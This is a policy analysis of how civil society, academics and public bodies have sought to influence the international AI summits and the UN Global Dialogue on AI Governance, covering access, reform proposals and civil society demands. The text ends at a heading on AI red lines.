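# How civil society, academics and public bodies can influence AI development after the safety summits

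## The summits and what they left to others

Since November 2023, governments and AI companies have met at four international summits on AI, held at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. A fifth will follow in Geneva in June 2027. The summits began with the dangers of the most capable AI models and have since widened to include jobs, energy, investment and access for poorer countries. Each has ended in a declaration by governments, and those in Seoul and New Delhi also produced promises by companies. None of these texts is legally binding. That leaves others to turn the promises into rules, check whether companies keep them, and raise matters that the summits passed over.

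Much of this work falls to civil society, academics and public bodies. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as charities, unions, rights groups and campaigns. Academics work in universities and research institutes. Public bodies are state-funded institutions that act for the state, such as regulators, research funders, government testing institutes and US state attorneys general.

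Academics mainly bring knowledge. They can measure what a model does, and some carry out independent testing, in which the model's developer neither employs nor directs the testers. Because this testing can break a company's terms of use, researchers ask for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith under set rules. Public bodies have legal power, which academics and charities lack. A regulator can demand documents or impose a fine, and an attorney general can take a company to court. Civil society can put public pressure on politicians and firms, for instance by campaigning for a red line, a use or behaviour of AI that the law should prohibit outright. It can also lend legitimacy to a decision when it speaks for the people a system affects. That depends on its ties to those people, so a union with a million members has a stronger claim than a small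 think tank with one donor.

The categories overlap. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed plans for reforming the summits. Its thirty authors include people from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, as well as two employees of Google DeepMind, which has a stake in how the summits are reformed.

### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

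The United Kingdom hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It focuses mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but left each country to make its own policy.

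The summit's more tangible product was a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks. Some institutes now have "security" or another word in their names instead of "safety". Britain built the first from an existing task force, and the American standards agency, NIST, was to house a second. In *After the Summit*, a University of Southampton position paper, Hawes and Hall (2023) counted the British institute among the summit's gains but added that nobody yet knew where in government it would sit.

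The Seoul summit followed on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the main declaration, and ministers from twenty-seven countries and the Union signed a longer statement. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has the full texts. China, which had signed at Bletchley, signed neither. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises on testing and risk management, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and more joined later. The ministers also agreed to work with companies, civil society and academics to define thresholds, the levels at which a frontier model's risks become severe unless someone reduces them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

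At the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, France and its co-organiser India turned the focus to public-interest AI, which people build, pay for or govern to serve the public rather than mainly to make a profit. In the closing statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories announced a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network to study its effects on work. They gave safety a short paragraph, in which they "note" the voluntary commitments of the earlier summits. The word "threshold" does not appear. The Canadian copy lists fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports sixty-four signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The British government declined because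 it found too little in the text that was practical.

Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that the United States and China both endorsed the declaration from the February 2026 summit, a non-binding text on spreading the benefits of AI. Companies also made voluntary commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures, particularly those of the Global Majority (the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, where most people live). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained to Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with new urgency, but that none of this reached the official outcome. India's electronics minister expected more than $200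 billion of investment in AI and related technology in his country over two years.

Counts of the New Delhi signatories differ because countries kept joining and because some reports left out international organisations. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that on 21 February the minister spoke of eighty-six countries and two organisations, eighty-eight in all. By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to ninety-one, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The latest official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), adds Colombia, for a total of ninety-two: ninety countries, the European Union and IFAD, the United Nations fund for agricultural development.

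### What the series lacks

Unlike most long-running international meetings, the AI summits have no secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare the agenda, keep the records and remind governments what they agreed last time. Each host assembles its own team and largely chooses its own subject, which partly explains why thresholds were a task for ministers in May but were missing from the leaders' statement the following February.

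There is also no set way of choosing hosts. At Bletchley the organisers announced a summit in South Korea for March 2024 and one in France for that November, but the first took place two months late and the second three months late. It became certain only at New Delhi that Switzerland would host in 2027. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-host in 2027 and host in 2028, but Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* described this as unconfirmed. At a meeting covered in the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, Swiss officials said only that the Emirates and Japan were both interested in later summits. This uncertainty is a nuisance for ministries but a serious obstacle for charities that have to raise travel money a year ahead, and the Tech Policy Press article argues that it traps civil society in a cycle of reacting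 to whatever the next host decides.

The promises have little legal force, and nobody at the summits monitors them. The New Delhi Declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. After the deadline for the Seoul companies' safety frameworks passed, a civil society tracker graded them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the tracker's finding that six of the sixteen companies had fully complied.

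Velasco and colleagues, writing before Paris, credited this looseness with much of the summits' early success. They argued that presidents and prime ministers put effort into an event they could shape to their own interests, and might put in less if a standing bureaucracy ran it. They therefore proposed modest changes: a small core staff would carry over from one summit to the next, countries would bid to host two years ahead, and the past, present and coming hosts would plan together. In 2025 the ITU report described the series as already becoming more structured. A year later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in an update to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, still found informal governance, agendas that depend on the host and an ad hoc secretariat, and judged that these limit the summits' effect on policy. Political opposition hinders a more formal structure as much as neglect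 does. At New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected the idea of centralised oversight of AI.

The next test will be the Geneva summit. The Swiss government has set it for 21 and 22 June 2027 and says it wants to push for the participation of all, including developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). It has put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge, with a budget of almost six million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

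### The question that Hawes and Hall asked

Many of these difficulties were visible within weeks of the first summit. Ben Hawes, a technology policy consultant, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had just joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI, published their paper in December 2023 to ask how people could influence AI development from then on "in the interests of societies globally".

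Hawes and Hall liked the summit more than many critics did. It had come together fast, brought in China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, and started collaboration on long-term risks that no other forum seemed about to take up. Their first complaint was that it concentrated on what frontier models might one day do and had little to offer people whom AI systems were already harming, for example through bias or the loss of privacy. They thought it reasonable to suspect that large technology companies had steered it that way, since such companies had a record of playing down known risks and heading off regulation. That would be close to regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. They offered no direct evidence for this suspicion, and they acknowledged that work on long-term risks had not obviously held back work on present ones.

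Hawes and Hall found criticism of the guest list harder to answer. Governments, major AI companies and some research institutions attended, but few human rights organisations did. If important interests had no voice in AI policy, they argued, somebody should propose specific ways to bring them in and give them power, because a shared picture of how inclusion could work "would be more powerful than appeals to the principle". They suggested an international effort to map which AI issues countries already handled together, which they did not, and whose interests had no influence. They also wanted ways to influence governments that had few experts of their own. Their models were human rights and the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for reducing poverty and other ills.

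These are models of agreed aims, and the paper has less on how a demand from a rights group would influence a decision inside an AI company. It also conflates participation with influence, though a group can take part in discussions without changing the outcome.

### Four stages of influence

"Influence" can mean any of four stages: gaining access to a process, changing the text it produces, creating a duty that someone can check or enforce, and changing what companies or governments do.

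Suppose a patients' charity has collected forty reports of chatbots recommending dangerous doses of medicine, and wants AI companies to have to report such errors to the authorities. The health ministry gives it a seat on the group drafting a code for medical chatbots. The charity now has access, but nothing has changed for patients. Some months later, the group adds to the draft that developers "should report serious errors where appropriate". The text has changed, but companies can hardly break it because it lets them decide when reporting is appropriate. The charity then goes to parliament, which passes a law giving developers a duty to report every serious error to the medicines regulator within fifteen days. The regulator may inspect their records and fine them. Conduct changes only when companies file reports, find the fault behind the errors and correct their models, so that fewer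 patients read dangerous advice.

The charity could have stalled at any stage. The ministry might have listened and then ignored it, or the regulator might have had the power to inspect but no staff who could understand the records. The charity could also have skipped most of these stages. A front-page story can shame a company into fixing its chatbot within a week, without any seat, text or law, but the company can undo the fix just as quickly.

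Some promises are more than text but less than a binding duty. Anyone can check whether a company that signed at Seoul published its safety framework on time, but nobody can compel it to. The declarations are mostly weaker. At Bletchley, governments wrote that companies, civil society and academia "will need to work together" with them, which is at most a change of text. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention civil society by name and uses only the word "multistakeholder", the usual term for a process in which governments, companies, civil society and academics all take part.

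### Why influence is hard to prove

Suppose a law on chatbot errors passes and a charity claims the credit. Testing that claim would require knowing what parliament would have done without the charity, which nobody can observe. Hospitals may have lobbied for the same law, or the minister may have wanted it all along and invited the charity to make it more appealing. Everyone involved also has reasons to distort the story. The charity's donors like victories, and the ministry prefers to look independent. Some influence leaves no trace, as when a company persuades officials never to put a subject on the agenda.

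Researchers usually try one of three methods. The first is to trace the decision step by step, collecting drafts, minutes, letters and dates, and checking whether they fit the charity's account better than a rival one. If the phrase "within fifteen days" appears in the charity's March letter and first appears in the bill in April, and an official's note cites the letter, there is good evidence that the charity influenced the wording. This is the most convincing method when the papers exist, but it is slow and covers one decision at a time, and negotiators seldom release their drafts.

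A quicker way is to ask participants whom they found influential. They know things that no document records, but they remember selectively and tend to overrate whoever was most visible. The same caution applies to the claim by Velasco and colleagues (2025) that the summits strengthened safety teams inside AI companies. They drew on a workshop that included summit organisers, who were well placed to know but had reason to think well of their own work.

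The remaining method compares what a group demanded with what it got. Suppose the ministry first proposed thirty days for reporting an error, while the charity asked for five and the companies for sixty. If the final limit is fifteen days, it has moved fifteen of the twenty-five days, or 60 per cent of the way, from the ministry's proposal to the charity's. Researchers can repeat this calculation over hundreds of demands to see which kinds of group tend to get more of what they asked for. However, the calculation does not show why a group got what it wanted. If the hospitals had asked for fifteen days from the start, the charity may have contributed nothing.

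The change of direction at the Paris summit shows that different methods of judging influence can lead to very different conclusions. Critics of Bletchley had asked for more attention to present harms and a wider range of participants, and the Paris statement covers work, energy and inequality and records that civil society was present. If we compare demands with outcomes, the critics did well. But the host sets the agenda, and France may have had its own reasons for these changes. Some policymakers told Nolan that the series began to move from governance towards commerce in Paris, and a government seeking investment might also have wanted less talk of catastrophe. To decide between these accounts, we would need the drafts of the statement and a record of who asked for each change.

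## Taking part in the summits

Outsiders seldom see drafts of summit declarations. Officials negotiate the text before the leaders arrive, working under sherpas, the personal representatives of presidents and prime ministers. A group that wants to change the wording has to reach those officials months ahead, and most ways of taking part in a summit don't give access to them.

### The ways in

Groups needed an invitation to enter the main event until 2026, when the New Delhi summit became the first to admit people without one. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at 100 people at Bletchley, more than 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi. It gives no figure for Seoul, where much of the summit took place online. The numbers are hardly comparable, since Bletchley's 100 were chosen guests, while New Delhi's total includes members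 of the public at an event that resembled a trade fair.

Twelve of the civil society guests at Bletchley signed the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group. Seven were organisations and five were individuals with posts at universities or research institutes. These signatories alone would make up about an eighth of a hundred guests, a larger share than the criticism of the summit might suggest. But nearly all of them worked in Britain or the United States, and the signatories complained that the government had invited only a small subset of the groups working on AI, and that this subset could not speak for everyone the technology affects.

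The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws against harms that AI was already causing. They also wanted new laws that would require independent testing, establish liability for harm and let regulators impose penalties. Companies, they wrote, "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework". They published these demands on the summit's first day, too late to change the declaration that governments published the same day.

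Groups not invited to a summit could take part in the consultations before it. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes 24 events, most of them attended by ministers, at which officials heard from hundreds of people and organisations. Some were run with bodies such as the Royal Society and the trade association techUK. However, the government had published its five objectives before the consultations, and it released its summary of the views it heard only the day before the summit. The summary also mixes opinions that many participants held with points that only one person made. The summit did commission an international scientific report, which matched participants' request for a single assessment of the world's evidence on AI risks. But the passage reporting that request also says Britain would be well placed to lead such work, so ministers may have had the idea already.

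France gave outsiders a longer role, with a steering committee drawn from different kinds of organisation and working groups that met between summits. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* lists the programme's five streams as public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. There was also a public consultation. Hickok, Mohan and their co-authors at Tech Policy Press judged that the groups' impact varied and that access to the main summit remained restricted. India also used working groups, and published their results. It added "expert engagement groups" and gave official accreditation to events that other organisations ran before the summit.

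The Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* is an unusually full account of how the organisation used these openings. The Initiative, whose members include technology companies, academics and rights groups, reports that it and its partner, the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, began talking to Indian officials in March 2025, eleven months before the summit. They held seven preparatory events, from Oslo to Cape Town, and the government accredited four of them. They also contributed to two expert groups and supported the travel of 52 civil society leaders, mostly from the Global Majority. During the summit week they ran a forum for academics and civil society, with close to 300 people, and then a larger public meeting that India recognised as an official satellite event. Civil society made up 40 per cent of those at the public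 meeting, government 13 per cent and industry 10 per cent.

This took two well-connected organisations a year of work, and the sponsors of the larger meeting included Google, Amazon and the MacArthur Foundation. A small charity could not do the same, but it might get one of the 52 tickets.

People can use side events to form alliances and agree on what to ask for, although most of the officials who could grant their requests are elsewhere. Conversation can also be more open. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, told Computer Weekly that the side events in Paris allowed "freer conversations", with more open anger about the market power of a few companies than she had heard at any other big AI gathering.

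### The closed sessions

Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) report in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the hosts have consistently kept the second day for private talks between governments and companies, with very few civil society people present. Amba Kak, one of the paper's four authors, heads the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, and spoke in the second-day session at Bletchley. In her speech, which the institute published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she told ministers and chief executives that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". She argued that data, computing power and talent were accumulating in a handful of firms. She added in written comments that the testing promises companies had just made would stay fragile until legislators put them into national law.

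Kak hoped for "a very different room" in Korea and France. After Seoul, civil society groups and technical experts still asked for workers and the public to have a larger part, and still worried that narrow corporate interests dominated AI safety. The Paris summit had more streams and many more people, but *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* (Sarkar, 2026) records criticism that the French invited very few civil society and academic organisations to the official event, and even fewer from the Global Majority. In New Delhi, anybody could register for the wider summit, but the organisers kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives.

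### How open New Delhi was

The Indian organisers still have a good case that theirs was the most open summit so far. They let in the public, put civil society sessions on the main programme, and brought the series to a Global Majority country for the first time. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office who had signed the Bletchley communiqué, praised the end of the invitation-only rule. She also said it was paradoxical to shut civil society out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the technology executives came. Alanoca and Okolo note that the organisers had put the panel where she said this in a distant room, in the last session of the last day.

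Before the summit opened, Apar Gupta, the founder of the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, went through its programme of 793 public events. In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), he found that government bodies were involved in organising about 40 per cent of them, while multinational companies and industry associations organised about another 35 per cent. The programme included a plenary for leaders and a roundtable for chief executives but nothing of similar rank for unions, rights defenders or marginalised communities. In a rough keyword search, he also found that words such as "accountability", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries.

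Gupta's count, which he offers as a criticism, also supports the organisers' case. If his two categories do not overlap, about a quarter of the events, or some 200, had other organisers, such as universities, charities and international bodies. Earlier summits had compact official programmes, so outsiders probably had far more space at this one than ever before. Counting organisers is also a crude way to measure control, since ministries can invite their critics and charities their sponsors. The lack of a civil society plenary is stronger evidence, because it concerns access to decision-makers.

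Some people could not take up the offer. The summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and Gupta reported hotel rooms costing up to $6,000 a night.

### Whether to attend at all

A month before the New Delhi summit, Deshmukh and colleagues asked fellow campaigners, "Should we even engage?" Their main concern was that summits take time away from national politics and from local disputes over data centres, where they thought campaigners had most power over the AI industry. They also feared that attending might do harm, because summits that celebrate voluntary promises can give the impression of progress while companies carry on as before.

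Gupta gives an example that strengthens this argument. In 2023, when India led the G20 group of large economies, its members adopted a framework for digital public infrastructure (state-backed systems for services such as identity and payments) that included commitments on human rights and transparency. In the same period, India passed a data protection law that lets the government exempt public bodies and, according to transparency activists, fundamentally weakened the right to information. In terms of the four stages, campaigners could have secured the text they wanted without changing the host government's conduct.

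Even so, Deshmukh and colleagues gave reasons for using the summits. They argued that a host's theme starts a debate the host does not control. Bletchley's focus on future risks provoked wide discussion of present harms. When France chose public-interest AI, many groups used the theme to argue that public alternatives would fail unless governments also tackled the dominance of the largest firms. Deshmukh and colleagues expected India's talk of leading the Global South to offer a similar opportunity. They did not think the contest was fair, however, and recalled that President Macron's boasting about French companies was what lasted in the news from Paris.

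At the New Delhi summit, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, played down AI's energy use by saying that training a human also takes a lot of energy. Alanoca and Okolo argue for attending the summits because, in their view, such comparisons go unchallenged when civil society is not actively engaged. That is true at the summit itself, but a researcher can rebut a speech from home the same afternoon, and may reach more people that way.

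The Global Network Initiative and its Delhi partner accept much of the criticism but are the most committed to reform from within. Writing for Tech Policy Press, their staff described a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but largely exclude it from setting agendas and making decisions. They conclude that the summits need better procedures, and offer their own work in India as evidence that patience gets results. They believe that their year of meetings made the government more open to outsiders, and that their contributions to the expert groups helped to shape the companies' voluntary commitments on multilingual AI.

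If so, they not only gained access but helped to change a text, which few outside groups can show they have done. But companies had little reason to resist on languages. Deshmukh and colleagues had asked in advance whether the attention to linguistic diversity would support local alternatives or just help the dominant chatbots reach more customers. A commitment that a company wanted anyway is weak evidence of influence over it. A promise that cost the companies money or markets would be better evidence, and none of the groups points to one that it obtained at New Delhi.

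The dispute is partly about what each group gives up by attending. An organisation with a bill before its own parliament has a strong reason to stay at home. One from a country with no AI bill and few officials working on AI may find a summit the easiest place to meet its own minister, along with funders and allies. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, took a middle course. During the Paris summit it joined a separate coalition of more than 100 civil society organisations on sustainable AI, as it explains in *AI Action Summit in Paris*. It used the attention the summit attracted without needing to win anything in the official text.

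### What the proposed reforms would cure

Velasco and colleagues mainly want a summit that can reach agreements on the most advanced AI, while the Global Network Initiative and its partner want one that outsiders can shape. Some reforms serve both aims, but others advance one at the expense of the other.

There is agreement that the summits should have a secretariat. It would give successive hosts a shared record of earlier summits and outside groups a permanent place to send their proposals, though no one would be required to read them. Velasco and colleagues favour a small core staff that would grow as needed, and such a staff could do this work.

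A multi-year agenda would reduce the rush to prepare after each host chooses a theme. A charity that knew in 2027 that the 2029 summit would discuss AI in hospitals could raise money, collect cases and find allies in time. But who writes the agenda matters as much as how early it appears. In the plan by Velasco and colleagues, a committee of leading AI countries would write the part on advanced AI, with advice from experts. Civil society would get more notice of the agenda but still have little say in it.

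The two aims conflict over membership, which would depend on set criteria instead of the host's discretion. Velasco and colleagues propose two tracks. The first, on governing advanced AI, would consist of governments that meet tests such as national AI capability or jurisdiction over leading developers. Major AI companies would join them, perhaps as observers. The second, on AI in the public interest, would include a wider range of countries and voices. They suggest fifteen countries and the European Union as possible members of the first track, and none of the fifteen is in Africa or Latin America. They also recommend concentrating political declarations on the first track.

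They argue that small groups reach agreements more easily, and that poorer countries already have a voice in larger forums such as the United Nations. This is a serious argument, and very large conferences do often produce agreements with little substance. But the plan would turn the exclusion that Kak complained of in 2023 into a rule, with companies closer to the negotiations than the people their products affect. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes the opposite, "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. It cites internet governance, where the annual Internet Governance Forum and similar meetings have long brought these groups together. Joint sessions would address the separation between the panels and the negotiations more directly than any other reform, provided that governments did not move the real bargaining elsewhere.

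Tracking commitments would address the problem of hosts forgetting promises. Velasco and colleagues suggest that ministers and technical staff meet between summits to review progress, and the Global Network Initiative and its partner want a framework that follows each commitment from one summit to the next. Both proposals would need commitments precise enough to check, unlike a pledge to "work together".

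The most practical demand is for travel funds and help with visas, the request the Global Network Initiative heard most consistently at a meeting on the Geneva summit. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), a collection from the AI conference GenAI Zürich and the peace foundation ICT4Peace, includes proposals for fast-track visas and financial compensation for people from lower-income countries. These measures would quickly improve access, but on their own they would only bring more people to the same panels.

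The Swiss collection also calls for openness about who receives invitations, how the host sets the agenda and how submissions affect the results. This idea has attracted less attention than a secretariat, but it would cost little and would help with a problem found throughout the summit series. If a host published each main proposal with a brief note on whether it was accepted and why, outside groups would know which of their proposals had failed and why, and researchers could check claims of influence against a record.

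### What Switzerland has announced

Swiss preparations were under way almost fifteen months before the summit. On 1 April 2026, two Swiss ambassadors helped to lead the invitation-only roundtable behind the collection by GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace. An online call brought in 55 submissions. The organisers published the contributors' names. The 42 people at the roundtable included staff of Amazon's cloud business, the chipmaker Nvidia and the telecoms company Swisscom, and several from the technical university ETH Zürich. No trade union appears in the list. The discussion nevertheless produced warnings against a "closed club" and merely symbolic participation.

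The Swiss Federal Council announced the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" that August in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and promised that sponsors' money would not influence the agenda or the political outcomes. The promise answers one worry about corporate capture, but the Council did not explain how outsiders could verify it. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the federal communications office BAKOM, describes a programme called Road to Geneva, which includes preparatory events, as well as consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Organisers can announce their events on the summit's website.

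This resembles India's accreditation scheme, and industry gatherings can easily use the official label. An early example is the Trust Valley Days, a gathering of the Lake Geneva region's digital-trust sector, which met under the label in Lausanne in September to discuss sovereignty, security and AI governance, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The association digitalswitzerland, an official partner, announced plans for its own large side event in *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*.

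The Geneva summit will also be easier to combine with other meetings. The Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists the summit alongside PAIRS, a symposium on public participation in AI, and AI for Good, ITU's annual summit, so one trip could cover all three. But Alanoca and Okolo are wary of AI for Good as a model because almost half of its speakers in 2025 came from technology companies.

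The Swiss president said in New Delhi that he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. Such cooperation would be a step towards a longer-term agenda. The August announcements refer to results that last beyond the summit, but not to a secretariat or a system for tracking promises.

They do not mention a travel fund either. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) calls the budget rather small. But if the flight, visa and lodging for one participant cost 4,000 francs, bringing fifty people would cost 200,000 francs, or roughly 3 per cent of the six million. The Global Network Initiative and its partner supported about that many people in India. A sponsor could cover this amount without having any say over the agenda.

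Joint sessions would cost even less. In July 2026 Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge of the summit preparations, spoke at the first UN dialogue on AI governance on behalf of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of some forty governments that Switzerland chaired that year. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported on his speech, and La Télé reported that he also urged the United Nations to set an example in its own practices. The Swiss government's August plans leave open whether outside groups will be allowed to attend the leaders' meeting in Geneva.

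## The UN dialogue and the campaign for AI red lines

Rösti spoke in July 2026 at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly United Nations meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. The Dialogue already has several things that reformers want from the summits, including a secretariat, dates set well ahead and registration instead of invitations, but governments don't sign anything at the end.

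### How the Dialogue differs from the summits

The Dialogue is mandated by UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, whereas a summit depends on a government offering to host it. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) reports that the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, without a vote, on 26 August 2025 after months of negotiation. The resolution also created a scientific panel, which reports to each Dialogue. The resolution, as quoted by ITU, calls the Dialogue an "informal" meeting, so its task is modest despite its firm mandate.

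Every UN member state may attend the dialogue. The president of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors to chair each round, and three UN bodies and the Secretary-General's office share the secretariat. Companies, academics and civil society can register for each session, send written submissions and join regional consultations. Global Partners Digital's guide for campaigners, *UN AI Governance*, rates the process "partly open" and warns that taking part one year does not guarantee a place the next. In 2026, non-governmental organisations could apply to co-chair one of the thematic discussions, according to the United Nations.

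The discussions cover seven subjects named in the resolution, grouped into four themes: the social, economic and other effects of AI; the gap between countries in access and skills; safety and whether different countries' rules are compatible; and human rights, including transparency and human oversight.

Afterwards the two co-chairs write a summary. Governments do not negotiate it, which reduces its political weight, as Global Partners Digital points out. This helps outside groups because delegations cannot strike out sentences they dislike, but it also leaves the summary without any promises from governments. At best, a group gets access and a change of text, the first two of the four stages of influence.

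### The first round

The co-chairs for 2026, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, spent months consulting online, in person and in writing. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other stakeholder group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. At Bletchley, by comparison, nearly all the civil society guests who signed the joint communiqué worked in Britain or the United States.

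In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (January 2026), the Center on International Cooperation, a research group at New York University, warned against "two days of scripted national statements". It wanted a process that would run across the first two Dialogues. The meeting included thematic sessions and panels, but also so many national statements that the co-chairs had to carry the list of speakers over to the second day, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* session.

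Civil society shared the main stage with governments, unlike on the leaders' day in New Delhi. On the second day, Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of groups working on internet rights, gave a keynote in a plenary with governments (APC, 2026). However, five civil society coalitions complained afterwards that there had been few chances for direct exchange with governments and that too few women and Indigenous people had taken part. They also asked for two weeks' notice of panel changes and for confirmation that speakers were on the list, which suggests that some had found out late whether they would speak.

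More than 3,000 people attended the dialogue, including over sixty ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page also lists 163 delegations. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives higher figures of over 4,200 people from nearly 170 states.

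On 8 September the co-chairs released an eighteen-page summary naming four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The first is that AI holds promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so the co-chairs call for investment and cooperation. The third is that human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone, which makes the United Nations a useful place to meet.

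### Six demands and what became of them

The five coalitions released their own account on 31 July, after the meeting but before the co-chairs' summary. The *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published by the Global Network Initiative, contains dozens of demands, many of which state exactly what the summary should include. Because these demands are precise and predate the summary, readers can compare them with the outcomes.

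The table compares six of the demands with the four areas of convergence. These areas are the most valuable places for a demand to appear, because the co-chairs present what is in them as something countries are coming to agree on. A demand marked absent may still appear elsewhere in the eighteen pages, for example as a point that some speakers made.

| Demand | What the coalitions wanted | Closest words among the areas of convergence | Result |
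|---|---|---|---|
| Broader capacity-building | Technical, institutional and human rights skills, so that countries can govern AI and data as well as use them | Build capacity, "not access alone", including technical and institutional capacity | Adopted, without the human rights skills |
| Human rights impact assessments | Assessments by states and companies before harm occurs | Consider human rights "throughout the AI life cycle" | Weakened |
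| Seats for under-represented groups | Plenary speaking roles for civil society, with special attention to groups such as Indigenous Peoples, workers and women | More "multistakeholder engagement" | Weakened |
| Environmental footprint | Mandatory assessments across the supply chain, and a place among the priorities for 2027 | None | Absent |
| Liability | Global cooperation on tracing harm to design choices and dividing responsibility between firms | None | Absent |
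| Red lines | Prohibitions or moratoria, with a list of examples | None | Absent |

The demand that survived most intact requires the least of companies and powerful states. Demands that would have given somebody a duty either lost that duty or were dropped. A journalist or a court can check whether a ministry has written an impact assessment by asking to see it, but nobody can check whether the ministry has "considered" human rights.

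The environment is the oddest omission, because the coalitions were not the only ones to raise it. One of them, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), had asked in May for the Dialogue to acknowledge AI's negative environmental effects and to discuss impact assessments. In the first thematic session, a speaker said that a dialogue could not be inclusive if the planet appeared only in the footnotes, according to a UN transcript. Yet the co-chairs described AI's implications as social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution uses the same six adjectives in the same order. The co-chairs seem to have reused wording that every country had already accepted. If so, the time to get the environment into the summary was a year before the meeting, when diplomats were negotiating the resolution.

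The adopted demand is poor evidence that the coalitions influenced the summary, because governments had wanted the same thing. The EJIL: Talk! article reviewed the national statements and found that access to AI technology, together with the capability to govern it, was a recurring theme that could bring countries together. The co-chairs would probably have written much the same sentence on capacity without the coalitions' involvement.

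Any influence over impact assessments would be hard to attribute, because a speaker in the human rights session also raised them, as another United Nations transcript shows. If the co-chairs had adopted the idea in full, that speaker, the coalitions and any delegation that agreed with them could all have claimed credit. The co-chairs had also been receiving submissions since the spring, so an early letter or an informal conversation might have mattered more than the July report.

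A group may have had influence even if its demands are absent from the text, because it may have kept something worse out. Several large delegations did not mention human rights in their statements, but the co-chairs still made human rights one of their four areas. The coalitions may have contributed to that, as may the European Union, Australia and Uruguay, which argued for it openly. The resolution had also already put the subject on the agenda.

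Comparing drafts of the summary from before and after 31 July would settle some of this. According to a Global Network Initiative report, participants at a side event in Geneva agreed that international forums on AI had not provided the promised transparency about how outside contributions shape the results.

### The campaign for red lines

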